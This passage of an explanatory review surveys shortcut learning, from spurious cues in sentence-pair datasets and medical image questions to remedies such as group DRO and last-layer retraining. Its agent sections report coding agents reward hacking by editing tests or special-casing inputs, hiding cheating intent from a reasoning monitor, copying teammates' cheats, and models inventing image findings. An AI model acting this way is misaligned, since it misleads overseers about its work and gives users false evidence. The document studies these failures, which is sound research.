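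The clues came from how people wrote the data. Crowd workers saw the first sentence, usually a photo caption, and wrote one sentence for each of the three answers. Denying a caption is a quick way to contradict it, so words like "nobody" and "never" were signs of contradiction. Workers could quickly write a sentence that followed from the caption by being vaguer, so words like "animal" and "outdoors" were signs that the second sentence followed from the first. Mentions of cats were also a sign of contradiction, presumably because so many of the captions were about dogs.

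To test whether leading models also rely on such clues, the researchers rescored three of them on only the SNLI pairs that the one-sentence classifier had got wrong. Accuracy fell from about 85% to about 70%. Some of the drop may have come from pairs that were hard for other reasons. The models had also learned more than the clues, since 70% is still about twice what guessing would give.

### Word overlap and the word "not"

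In the MultiNLI dataset, when every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the first usually implies the second, so a model could learn to check for shared words and ignore their order. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set in which this rule is wrong half the time. For example, "the doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "the doctor paid the actor" but does not imply it.

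The models tested on HANS included BERT, a Google language model that was then among the best available. BERT was right about most of MultiNLI's own test pairs. On HANS, it was nearly always right when the second sentence followed from the first, but it scored far below the 50% expected from guessing when the second sentence did not follow. As with the cow classifier on reversed backgrounds, a score well below chance means that the model was following a signal. In MultiNLI, pairs that fitted the word-overlap rule outnumbered pairs that broke it by about eight to one.

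*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) examined a BERT result that seemed too good. The task gives a claim and a reason, and asks which of two assumptions connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the incorrect one is that they all do. BERT scored 77%, only three points below untrained people, although it had no obvious source for the background knowledge such questions require.

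In 64% of the questions, the word "not" appeared in just one of the two assumptions, and that assumption was correct 61% of the time. Choosing it and guessing on the other questions would score only about 57%. BERT scored 71% when it saw only the two assumptions, without the claim or the reason, so it must have had other cues as well. Niven and Kao then added a copy of every question with the claim negated and the right and wrong assumptions swapped. Each cue now appeared as often in the wrong answer as in the right one, and BERT's accuracy fell to about 50%.

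### Grammar as a cue to the subject

The models in these early studies had each learned a single task. A modern chatbot answers questions on any subject, so it first has to work out what kind of answer is needed. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) asked in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* whether a model might do this partly by grammar. If most geography questions in its training data share one sequence of parts of speech and most film questions share another, the model could infer the subject from the sequence.

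They trained OLMo-2, a family of openly available language models, on 21,606 statements that each linked two names, such as Paris and France. The statements covered places, people, organisations and creative works, and each type of fact had its own sentence pattern. The wording was deliberately bland: one name "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the other. The models then had to supply the second name, either in the pattern that training had used for that type of fact or in a pattern from another subject area. The researchers also varied the words. These are the results for the largest model, as the share of correct answers:

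| Wording of the prompt | Pattern from the same subject | Pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Memorizing the pairs can't explain the gap between the columns, because a model that had only memorized that Paris goes with France would do equally well in both. Replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference as long as the familiar pattern stayed. The two smaller models behaved similarly but did worse on paraphrases.

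In the study's controlled tests, grammar alone rarely produced the correct answer. When random words filled the familiar sentence pattern, the three models were right only 13% to 24% of the time. The study's most striking example, in which a model answers "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", is therefore not typical.

The design also made the shortcut hard to avoid, because the wording was so bland that only the sentence pattern indicated which type of fact the model should supply. The experiment shows that a language model can learn to link grammar with subject matter, but not how often ordinary training data teach it to. Tests on models that the researchers had not trained in this way gave mixed results. On a set of tweets labelled by mood, OLMo-2-7B's score dropped from 0.85 to 0.48 when a prompt with synonyms used a sentence pattern from another subject area,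 while Meta's Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 either way. On a version of the SNLI sentence pairs, OLMo-2-7B's score dropped by 0.15 and Llama's by 0.03.

### Medical questions without the image

Companies often advertise a model's abilities with its scores on medical exams, where many questions include a scan or photograph. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study later published in *Nature Medicine*, tested how much such scores depend on the images. It gave six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. For closer tests, the researchers selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Many of these asked little more than "What is the diagnosis?" The table gives the preprint's results for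 GPT-5.

| Change to the questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Image removed, 1,141 JAMA questions | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Image removed, 743 NEJM questions | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Image removed, 175 questions that need it | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Options reordered, no image | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Options reordered, with image | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| All four wrong options replaced, no image | 37.7% | 20.0% |
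| All four wrong options replaced, with image | 66.3% | 90.9% |
| Image swapped for one that fits a wrong option, 40 questions | 83.3% | 51.7% |

GPT-5 lost under four points on the JAMA questions when the images were removed, so a high score on that set is weak evidence that a model can read the images. Three clinicians who rated the benchmarks for the study also judged JAMA's questions to be mostly answerable from the text.

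Random guessing would score 20% on the 175 questions that need the image, but four of the six models scored between 33% and 38% without it. GPT-4o had the lowest score, 3.4%, because it usually refused to answer, which was arguably the best behaviour.

Reordering the answers provides weaker evidence. With the options reordered, GPT-5 got ten fewer of the 175 questions right without the image and eight more right with it. Gu and colleagues suggest that the rise may be partly chance, and the same could be true of the drop.

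The researchers replaced wrong options with ones taken from other questions. This made the task easier with the image, since the new options had nothing to do with the picture, but without the image GPT-5's accuracy fell step by step to exactly chance. The clue that had raised it to 37.7% must therefore have been in the original set of options or in the model's memory of the published question. When the researchers replaced a single wrong option with "Unknown", four of the five models tested scored higher without the image. The models seem to have ruled out "Unknown" as a wrong answer instead of choosing it to indicate that the question couldn't be answered.

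The image swap changes both the picture and the correct answer. Gu and colleagues interpret GPT-5's fall to 51.7% as a sign that models rely on learned pairings of images and answers. But a model that ignored the picture would have repeated its old answers, 83.3% of which were now wrong, so it could have scored at most 16.7%. GPT-5 must therefore have used the new picture on at least a third of the questions. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how often the models stuck to the old answer, which the "shortcut rate" measures in the robot experiments.

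Asking the models to reason step by step on about 100 questions lowered accuracy for all but one of them. Some explanations described features that were not in the image, and others gave plausible medical reasons for a wrong answer.

### Is an informed guess a fault?

A doctor who had to answer these questions without the image would probably also score above 20%, by knowing which conditions are common and how examiners choose wrong options. Gu and colleagues call such guessing "not unreasonable" when the text offers so little. Their prompts told the models to reply only with an option, which left little room to express doubt. A model that can guess from the text alone may still use the image when it has one. GPT-5 clearly got some information from the images, since it scored 29 points higher with them than without.

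This objection is a better defense of the models than of the test. If a model can score 38% without the images, a score of 66% doesn't measure how well it reads them, even if every guess was sensible. The objection also doesn't justify the invented explanations. A model that guesses a diagnosis and then describes a finding in an image it never received gives a doctor false evidence, however reasonable the guess.

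Simple clues of this kind can be present without explaining much of a model's score. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo (2026) examined 839 questions from Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. A classifier that saw only surface features of the text got 34.4% right, about the same as always picking the longest option (34.6%). Guessing among the four options would be expected to get 25%. But the best language model scored 94.8%, and García-Hidalgo found no clear link between these surface features and which questions the models answered correctly.

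A second objection is that all six models in the Microsoft study are out of date. OpenAI alone has released several generations since GPT-5, so the percentages are little evidence of how well a current model reads a scan. But the questions are still flawed, because a newer model has at least as much opportunity to guess and may be better at it.

*Humanity's First Exam*, a 2026 paper by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, presents 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when the researchers required four correct answers in a row to all four variants.

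Few of the remaining mistakes look like shortcuts. An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to misperceiving an image, for instance by miscounting objects, and 8% to answering a familiar version of the question or accepting a false premise. For example, a model may give the textbook solution to a well-known riddle after someone has changed a key detail. This is a shortcut because the model relies on familiar wording that no longer predicts the answer. Errors in this 8% category made up less than 1% of all answers from the 18 models. The researchers had chosen questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower.

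The perception errors are harder to classify. A model that errs at random should fail a question on only some tries, while a model misled by a cue should fail it every time. Kelly and colleagues found both patterns in about equal numbers. Failures also clustered on particular variants. In one group of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused almost no failures. The study doesn't identify what about that variant misled models from different companies.

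### The coin at the end of the level

Agents, which are programs that act, can also learn the wrong rule. Many learn by reinforcement: they try actions, and training strengthens those that earn a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game with obstacles and monsters. The agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the right end of the level.

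The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still jumped over the obstacles and avoided the monsters, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Throughout training, getting the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward, much as shape and position had both separated the stars from the moons.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new setting keeps its skills but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. They distinguish it from the more familiar failure in which the agent becomes incompetent and tends to get stuck. In another of their games, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for.

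The word "goal" describes the agent's behaviour and doesn't have to mean that the agent represents a goal. A crude rule such as "keep moving right" would explain most of what the CoinRun agent did. The practical problem is the same either way, because the designers could not have determined from the training levels which rule the agent had learned.

### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, an agent earns reward without doing the intended task. The flaw is in the reward, whereas in CoinRun the reward was correct and the training levels were misleading. OpenAI described an early example in 2016, an agent trained on a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, catching fire and hitting other boats. It never finished the race, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players.

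Today the most studied cases involve agents that write software. Such an agent usually has to make its code pass automatic tests, and it can do so without solving the problem, for instance by editing the tests or by writing code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer. Like a classifier that uses a shortcut, the agent then scores well without doing the task, but the two cases differ in ways that affect how one would look for the problem.

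A classifier that takes a shortcut still gets most answers right on the ordinary test. The pneumonia model that recognised the hospital usually identified the patients with pneumonia, as long as they came from the hospitals in its training data. A hacked program is wrong even on the original task, but the grader accepts it. New data won't expose the error if the same faulty grader does the scoring. A better grader can help, such as hidden tests or a person who reads the code. Amazon's hiring tool is the earlier case most similar to a hacked program, because its labels may have been a poor measure of who would do the job well.

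A second difference is that a coding agent receives instructions in words, and these may explicitly forbid the hack it uses. Developers can teach a cow classifier to ignore the grass only through their choice of examples. Unlike a classifier, an agent can also report that the test is faulty.

Agents can also hide what they are doing. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes work by Baker and colleagues (2025), who used a second model to detect cheating by reading an agent's written reasoning. This worked until they made the monitor's output part of the training reward. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating but stopped writing down their intention to do so. A classifier's heat map may also be misleading, but training doesn't normally reward the classifier for producing a misleading one.

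### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid's experiments show that a small change can alter an agent's behaviour. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was deliberately wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An agent that passed all the tests had therefore almost certainly broken the first instruction.

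Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, it cheated in 7% of cases. In teams whose members could read a shared record of one another's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything. Vaid traced this to a sentence that only the teams had received, which stated that code would be accepted if it passed the tests the agents could see. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who saw an empty record but did not receive the sentence.

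Seeing a successful cheat had a much larger effect. When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of agents cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Agents cheated less often when the cheat was marked as rejected, but many still did. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

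Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat works as permission and also shows agents a method that passes. The second explanation helps explain why agents copied cheats that the record marked as rejected. Some agents may also have copied cheats more innocently, because they treated the tests as the definition of what the program should do, as programmers often do. When the record included a note that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86% to 44% for the older gpt-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for gpt-5.6-luna. Confusion about the task may therefore account for some of the cheating, but probably not most of it in gpt-5.6-luna, the model that Vaid used most.

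Vaid also placed one permanent cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. No submission carried a label. Over three rounds, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30%. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When honest agents gave warnings, the overall share stayed at 12%. The cheating didn't always carry over to a new problem, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved to a second one.

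A classifier's shortcut is fixed by training, so the same image produces the same answer regardless of what other classifiers output. In these experiments, the model and the rule stayed the same, but changing one line in a shared file changed the outcome. Testing an agent alone can therefore miss behaviour that appears in a team. The evidence is limited because every task was a programming problem with one bad test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

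Models also differ widely in how they respond to earlier cheating. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A single accepted cheat in the record raised the share of agents that cheated from 9% to 86% for OpenAI's gpt-4.1, but only from 17% to 58% for its gpt-5.6-terra. These differences may not hold in other tests. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied hacks from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

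## First view: shortcuts are a fault of training

Many machine-learning researchers blame shortcuts on training and try to fix them by changing the data or the learning algorithm. They point out that the usual training goal is a low average error, which a model can reach while failing on nearly all of the rare cases. They also point out that the usual algorithm learns easy cues before hard ones. Developers can change both the goal and the algorithm. In one experiment described below, the same network trained on the same pictures gets most of the rare cases wrong under one training goal and most of them right under another.

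### Why training favours easy cues

A neural network starts with random internal numbers called weights. For each training example, the algorithm computes a loss, which is large for a confident wrong answer and close to zero for a confident right one. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. This procedure is called gradient descent. A cue gains influence if relying on it lowers the loss, and cues that lower the loss quickly gain influence first.

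Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured how strong this preference can be. They defined a cue as simpler if the boundary that separates the classes has fewer straight pieces. The simplest cues need only one piece, while a cue whose values alternate between the classes in bands needs several. In their everyday example of telling white swans from bears, colour is a simple cue that fails on polar bears, and shape is a more complex one that almost always works.

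In one experiment, each picture was a handwritten digit stacked on top of a small photograph. One class had a zero above a car, and the other had a one above a truck. Either half was enough to solve the task, and a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. But four standard networks trained on the stacked pictures made the same predictions when the photographs were shuffled, and did no better than guessing when the digits were shuffled.

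Shortcuts usually raise accuracy on an ordinary test, but Shah and colleagues found a case where one lowered it. They built artificial data with one simple cue that could give the right answer 95% of the time and many complex cues that were always right. Networks trained on the complex cues alone reached 100% accuracy. With the simple cue added, they reached only about 95%, and they fell to 50% when the researchers shuffled that cue. Two common ways of making models more reliable, combining several networks and training on deliberately altered inputs, both failed to get the networks to use the complex cues.

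The researchers also proved that a small network develops this preference on a simplified version of the data. But their evidence comes from datasets built for the purpose, and they only hypothesize that real shortcuts are simpler than the intended cues. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such studies used artificial data because nobody had a general and rigorous definition of a feature. They provide one, but only for networks with a single layer between input and output.

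### How a learned cue starves the others

Simplicity explains why a network learns the easy cue first, but not why it fails to learn the others later. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named one explanation gradient starvation, and Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed it into a fuller theory in *Gradient Starvation* (2020).

Let $m$ be the score that a two-class model gives the correct answer, positive if the model favours that answer and negative if it favours the wrong one. The usual loss, and the strength with which an example pushes on the model during training, are

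$$\ell = \log(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad \left|\frac{d\ell}{dm}\right| = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}$$

At $m = 0$, where the model is undecided, the push is 0.5. At $m = 5$ it is 0.0067, about 75 times weaker. Once a network has learned to associate water with waterbirds, a picture of a duck on a lake may already have a high score, so the network gets little further push to learn from the duck's beak or feet.

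Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate this with a book of chess games in which a red arrow marks the best move. A network can predict every move in the book by following the arrows, so nothing in its training requires it to learn chess. They argue that learning the arrows is harmful only because the network fails to learn chess. They also proved that, in a simplified network with two linked cues, strengthening the dominant cue reduces the network's response to the weaker one.

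Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises extreme scores so that the network cannot keep lowering its loss by growing more confident in one cue. They tested it on recognising blond hair in the CelebA photographs, where few of the men are blond. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 92%. They also tested it on coloured handwritten digits, where colour predicted the label in training but mostly predicted the opposite label in the test. Accuracy rose from 24% to 68%. The network still relied on colour when that was the only cue, but it had also learned the digits' shapes.

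These results needed careful tuning. The researchers adjusted four settings for CelebA, and they used the test data to choose settings for the coloured digits. A developer facing an unknown shift would not have that data. The researchers also note that starvation can be useful if the dominant cue will keep working, because ignoring weaker cues may protect a network from overfitting.

### Predictive cues and available cues

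A cue can be easy to learn without being simple in Shah and colleagues' sense. A background, for example, may be easy to learn partly because it fills most of the picture. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how often it points to the right answer in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

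The researchers compared each network with a statistically optimal classifier, because some reliance on a less predictive cue can be sensible. In artificial data, networks often relied on the more available cue more than the optimal classifier did, and sometimes relied on it more than on the other cue even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks showed a stronger bias. In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label, a standard image network also relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when the smaller shape's colour was more predictive.

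Their theory gives a rule for this trade-off. Let $a$ be a cue's availability and $\mu$ a number that rises with its predictivity. A very wide two-layer network with a common kind of non-linear unit leans more on cue 1 than on cue 2 when

$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2$$

A cue that is right 90% of the time has a $\mu$ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a $\mu$ of 1.04. The network would therefore favour the less predictive cue if that cue were about a quarter more available than the other. A linear network would not have this bias. The proof relies on several approximations, and the difference between the cues appears only in a very high-order term, so the rule predicts which cue a network will favour but not by how much.

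Hermann and colleagues also tested ordinary image networks on photographs of birds. As the background became a better predictor of the bird in training, the networks relied on it far more than the optimal classifier would. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background and removing the background's colour each made the networks better at recognising birds in unusual places. This fits Bender and colleagues' suggestion, in the photoacoustic study, that shortcuts are more likely when the machine is easier to detect than the disease.

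### Average error and worst-group error

The bird photographs come from Waterbirds, the standard test for methods meant to prevent shortcuts. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They put 95% of the waterbirds on oceans or lakes and 95% of the landbirds in forests. The two types of bird and two types of background combine to form four groups.

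| Group | Training images | Share of all images | Accuracy of a background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |

A rule that uses only the background classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 images correctly, or 95%. A model that recognised every bird except the 56 waterbirds on land would score 98.8%, so correcting all 56 would raise average accuracy by 1.2 points. Misclassifying 2% of the landbirds on land would lower it by 1.5 points. For a training algorithm that minimises average error, a small improvement on the largest group therefore matters more than classifying every image in the smallest group correctly.

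The average-error objective shows the same thing. With $n$ examples, $n_g$ of them in group $g$, and an average loss of $L_g(\theta)$ in that group for a model with weights $\theta$, ordinary training looks for

$$\hat\theta_{\text{avg}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g(\theta)$$

Each group counts in proportion to its size. Sagawa and colleagues instead used group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which looks for

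$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

Only the group with the highest loss counts here, however small it is. If loss were the share of wrong answers, the background rule would have an average loss of 5% but a worst-group loss of 100%. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high losses during training, so those groups influence the model more.

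Changing the objective alone was not enough. With standard settings, large networks learned to classify every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. This brought all four losses close to zero and left the worst-group objective almost nothing to correct. On Waterbirds, a network trained the ordinary way averaged 97.3% on the test set but scored 60.0% on its worst group. Group DRO raised the worst-group score to 76.9%, but it made no difference on CelebA, where both methods scored 41.1%. The networks seem to have memorised the exceptions instead of learning what made them waterbirds, so overfitting on the rare images helped to conceal a shortcut.

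The researchers then made the usual penalty on large weights 10,000 times stronger, so the networks could no longer fit every training image, and the objective determined which images they got wrong. Ordinary training gave up accuracy on the rare images and scored 21.3% on the worst test group, while group DRO scored 84.6%. This is probably the clearest evidence for the view that training is at fault, because the images, the network and the penalty were the same in both runs.

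After tuning both methods, Sagawa and colleagues obtained worst-group accuracy of 63.7% with ordinary training and 91.4% with group DRO. Average accuracy, weighted by the groups' sizes in the training data, was 97.0% with ordinary training and 93.5% with group DRO. Some loss is expected because the background does help on images like those in training. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common the rare cases will be in use and how much harm errors on them cause.

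### Counting rare images more, or discarding common ones

Developers can also keep the average-error objective and change how much each example counts. For the four Waterbirds groups to have equal influence, each waterbird on land must count about 62 times as much as each landbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues did this by sampling each group equally often. The worst-group score rose to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA.

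Reweighting failed on MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset in which words like "never" are a sign of contradiction. It scored 64.8% on the worst group, slightly below ordinary training at 66.4%, while group DRO scored 77.7%. The researchers suggest that the fixed weights overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others. Group DRO can correct for this during training because its weights change with the losses.

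Discarding common examples also balances the groups. On Waterbirds, four equal groups can contain at most 224 images in total, so balancing them this way discards more than 95% of the data. Even so, the published worst-group score for this method is 89.1%. The method probably works with so few images because developers usually start with a network already trained on the more than one million photographs in ImageNet.

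A more selective approach removes the examples that teach the shortcut. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (ICLR 2025), Mulchandani and Kim found that networks learned a spurious correlation mainly from a small number of the examples that contained the cue. Their method removes a small part of the training data that includes these examples, without anyone having to identify the cue or the examples that contain it. They reported state-of-the-art results on established tests and also studied cues too weak for earlier methods to detect.

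Removing the examples that cause a shortcut may not help once a network has trained on them. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) first trained networks on data in which a few examples contained a spurious pattern, then deleted those examples and continued training for as long as before. On all three datasets, the networks remained about as sensitive to the pattern. A developer who finds a shortcut after training may therefore have to retrain the model from scratch.

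### Retraining only the last layer

Retraining a network from scratch takes a lot of computation, and may be unnecessary if the network has already learned the intended cue but doesn't rely on it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this with a version of Waterbirds in which every training image had the expected background. The network scored only 38.4% on the worst group when backgrounds varied. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it scored 94.0%, almost as high as a network trained on balanced backgrounds (94.7%). It could recognise the birds, but gave too much weight to the background when there was one.

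In their remedy, a developer first trains the network in the ordinary way, then replaces only its last layer, which combines the internal features into an answer. The new layer learns from a small dataset in which all groups are equally common, so the background no longer helps predict the answer. On the standard version of Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% but lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. Even with 1.2 million images, training the new layer takes minutes on a single graphics processor once the developer has computed the features.

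This seems to conflict with Shah and colleagues' finding that networks ignore complex cues. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the stacked-picture experiment with other digits, clothing, or cars and trucks in the lower half. When the top digit always matched the label during training, their networks also scored 0% on pictures whose halves conflicted. But a new classifier could usually identify the lower picture from the networks' internal features. The exception was the set with cars and trucks, the combination Shah and colleagues had used. The two findings are mostly compatible, because a network can encode a cue without using it to make predictions.

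The Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have been able to recognise birds before they were trained on the misleading data. But the stacked-picture networks had no pretraining, so it is less likely to explain the whole result.

Networks learn some biases in layers before the last, so retraining only the last layer does not fully correct them. Image networks tend to classify objects by texture, whereas people use shape. On pictures where the two conflict, a standard ImageNet network classified by shape 21% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with scrambled textures raised this to 34%, while training a whole network on such images raised it to 81%. However, full training also reduced accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76% to 60%.

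### Someone has to name the shortcut

The main objection to these methods is that most of them work only after someone has identified the cue. Group DRO requires labels showing which birds are on water, and last-layer retraining requires a dataset in which the background no longer predicts the bird. The cue in Waterbirds was known from the start because researchers had added the backgrounds themselves. In the COVID-19 X-rays, balancing the left–right markers would still have left the position of the patients' shoulders as a cue. Finding such cues is a testing problem, and may depend on people who know the setting.

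Developers may not have to name the cue exactly. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment without labels for which faces were men's. They gave the algorithm a related attribute, whether the person wore lipstick, along with four distractions such as glasses and smiling. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct attribute and 37.8% for ordinary training. However, lipstick is an unusually good stand-in for gender in photographs of celebrities, and someone still had to include it among the attributes.

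Other researchers try to infer the groups. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu and colleagues (2021) train a first network briefly, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and give these more weight when training a second. If the first network has learned to go by the background, its mistakes should include many of the 240 Waterbirds images in which bird and background don't match. Its training has to stop early because a fully trained network may make no mistakes on the training data. The first network's mistakes can also include blurred or mislabelled images unrelated to the shortcut.

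The table shows how such methods compare in worst-group accuracy, as reported by Kirichenko and colleagues.

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| Training twice | Tuning only | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| Discarding common examples | Training and tuning | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | Training and tuning | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
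| Retraining the last layer | Last layer and tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |

Training twice recovers much of the improvement without group labels on the training data. But it still uses group labels for tuning, when a developer compares settings and keeps the one with the best worst-group score. Kirichenko and colleagues say that nearly all methods in this field depend on such labels somewhere. The size of the improvement also depends on how well the ordinary network scores to begin with. Kirichenko and colleagues' ordinary network scored 74.9% on Waterbirds, 11 points more than the tuned one in Sagawa and colleagues' comparison.

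*Out of Spuriousity* (2024) shows why tuning without labels is hard. Its method removes some of a network's weights to reduce reliance on a shortcut, and does not need group labels. On CelebA, average accuracy barely changed as long as the researchers removed less than 70% of the weights. Worst-group accuracy varied more, and was highest when they removed about 40% to 50%. A developer who could see only average accuracy would have had little basis for choosing how many weights to remove.

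Groups that an algorithm infers may also differ from the ones that matter. *ExMap* (2024) infers groups from heat maps of what a network relied on, so they should at least reflect the network's behaviour. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) trains several classifiers to respond to different kinds of example within each class. On Waterbirds, one cluster contained compact diving birds, often on mismatched land backgrounds, while another contained gulls standing upright against varied backgrounds. The first cluster could help expose the background shortcut, but the second seems to reflect mostly size and pose.

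Methods of this kind cannot find exceptions that are missing from the data. In the stars and moons example, a developer would need new pictures or outside knowledge of which cue to prefer. Better training also cannot repair biased labels, which may have been the problem with Amazon's hiring tool.

### Benchmarks disagree about the best method

Even a developer who knows the cue may struggle to choose a remedy. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, examined published results for 22 methods and found that the standard benchmarks ranked them differently. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds but second worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in varied settings. Across all the methods, higher scores on Waterbirds tended to go with lower scores on NICO++. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA had only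 a mild positive correlation.

To find out why, the researchers measured how much of each benchmark's difficulty came from the spurious correlation. They trained one network normally and another with the groups reweighted, then compared how well each explained the worst group's labels:

$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{ordinary model})}$$

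A high $K$ means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot. $K$ was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++, where reweighting made results worse. NICO++ therefore seems to be difficult mainly for other reasons, and even the best method classified only 38% of its worst group correctly. The difference in method rankings between NICO++ and Waterbirds is weaker evidence against last-layer retraining than it appears, because the two benchmarks mostly measure different things.

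Bell and colleagues also checked whether each benchmark produced a clear worst group under ordinary training, separated good methods from bad ones, and agreed most with benchmarks of similar $K$. One image benchmark failed all three checks, and MultiNLI failed the last, which makes its scores in the table above harder to interpret. In their own comparison, a different method came first on Waterbirds, so the ranking is not fully stable even on one benchmark. Group DRO and simple reweighting or resampling were among the few methods that did consistently well.

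They advise calculating $K$ for the new dataset and using the method that did best on the most similar benchmark. This gave or tied for the best result on five of the eight datasets they tried. The gains were mostly small. On photographs of household objects from around the world, worst-group accuracy was 59.3%, compared with 58.7% for the method with the best average over all benchmarks. On another dataset, the recommended method scored eight points below the best alternative. Calculating $K$ also requires group labels, so the advice cannot help a developer who has not yet identified the cue.

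### Separating disease from confounder in medical images

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares training methods that try to keep information about the disease separate from information about a confounder in medical images. Most of these methods split a network's internal representation into two parts, one for predicting the disease and the other for predicting the confounder, and penalise any statistical dependence between the two. Adversarial training instead uses a single representation and trains the network to make the confounder unpredictable from it.

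The researchers used handwritten digits, with stroke thickness as the confounder, and two medical datasets. In chest X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the confounder was the patient's sex. In scans of the retina, the task was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, and the confounder was an artificial filter. In each training set, the confounder matched the label in 95% of images. The table gives the AUROC on a test with this link reversed. "Rebalancing" means showing the network the rare combinations of label and confounder more often. Distance correlation and mutual information are two measures of dependence.

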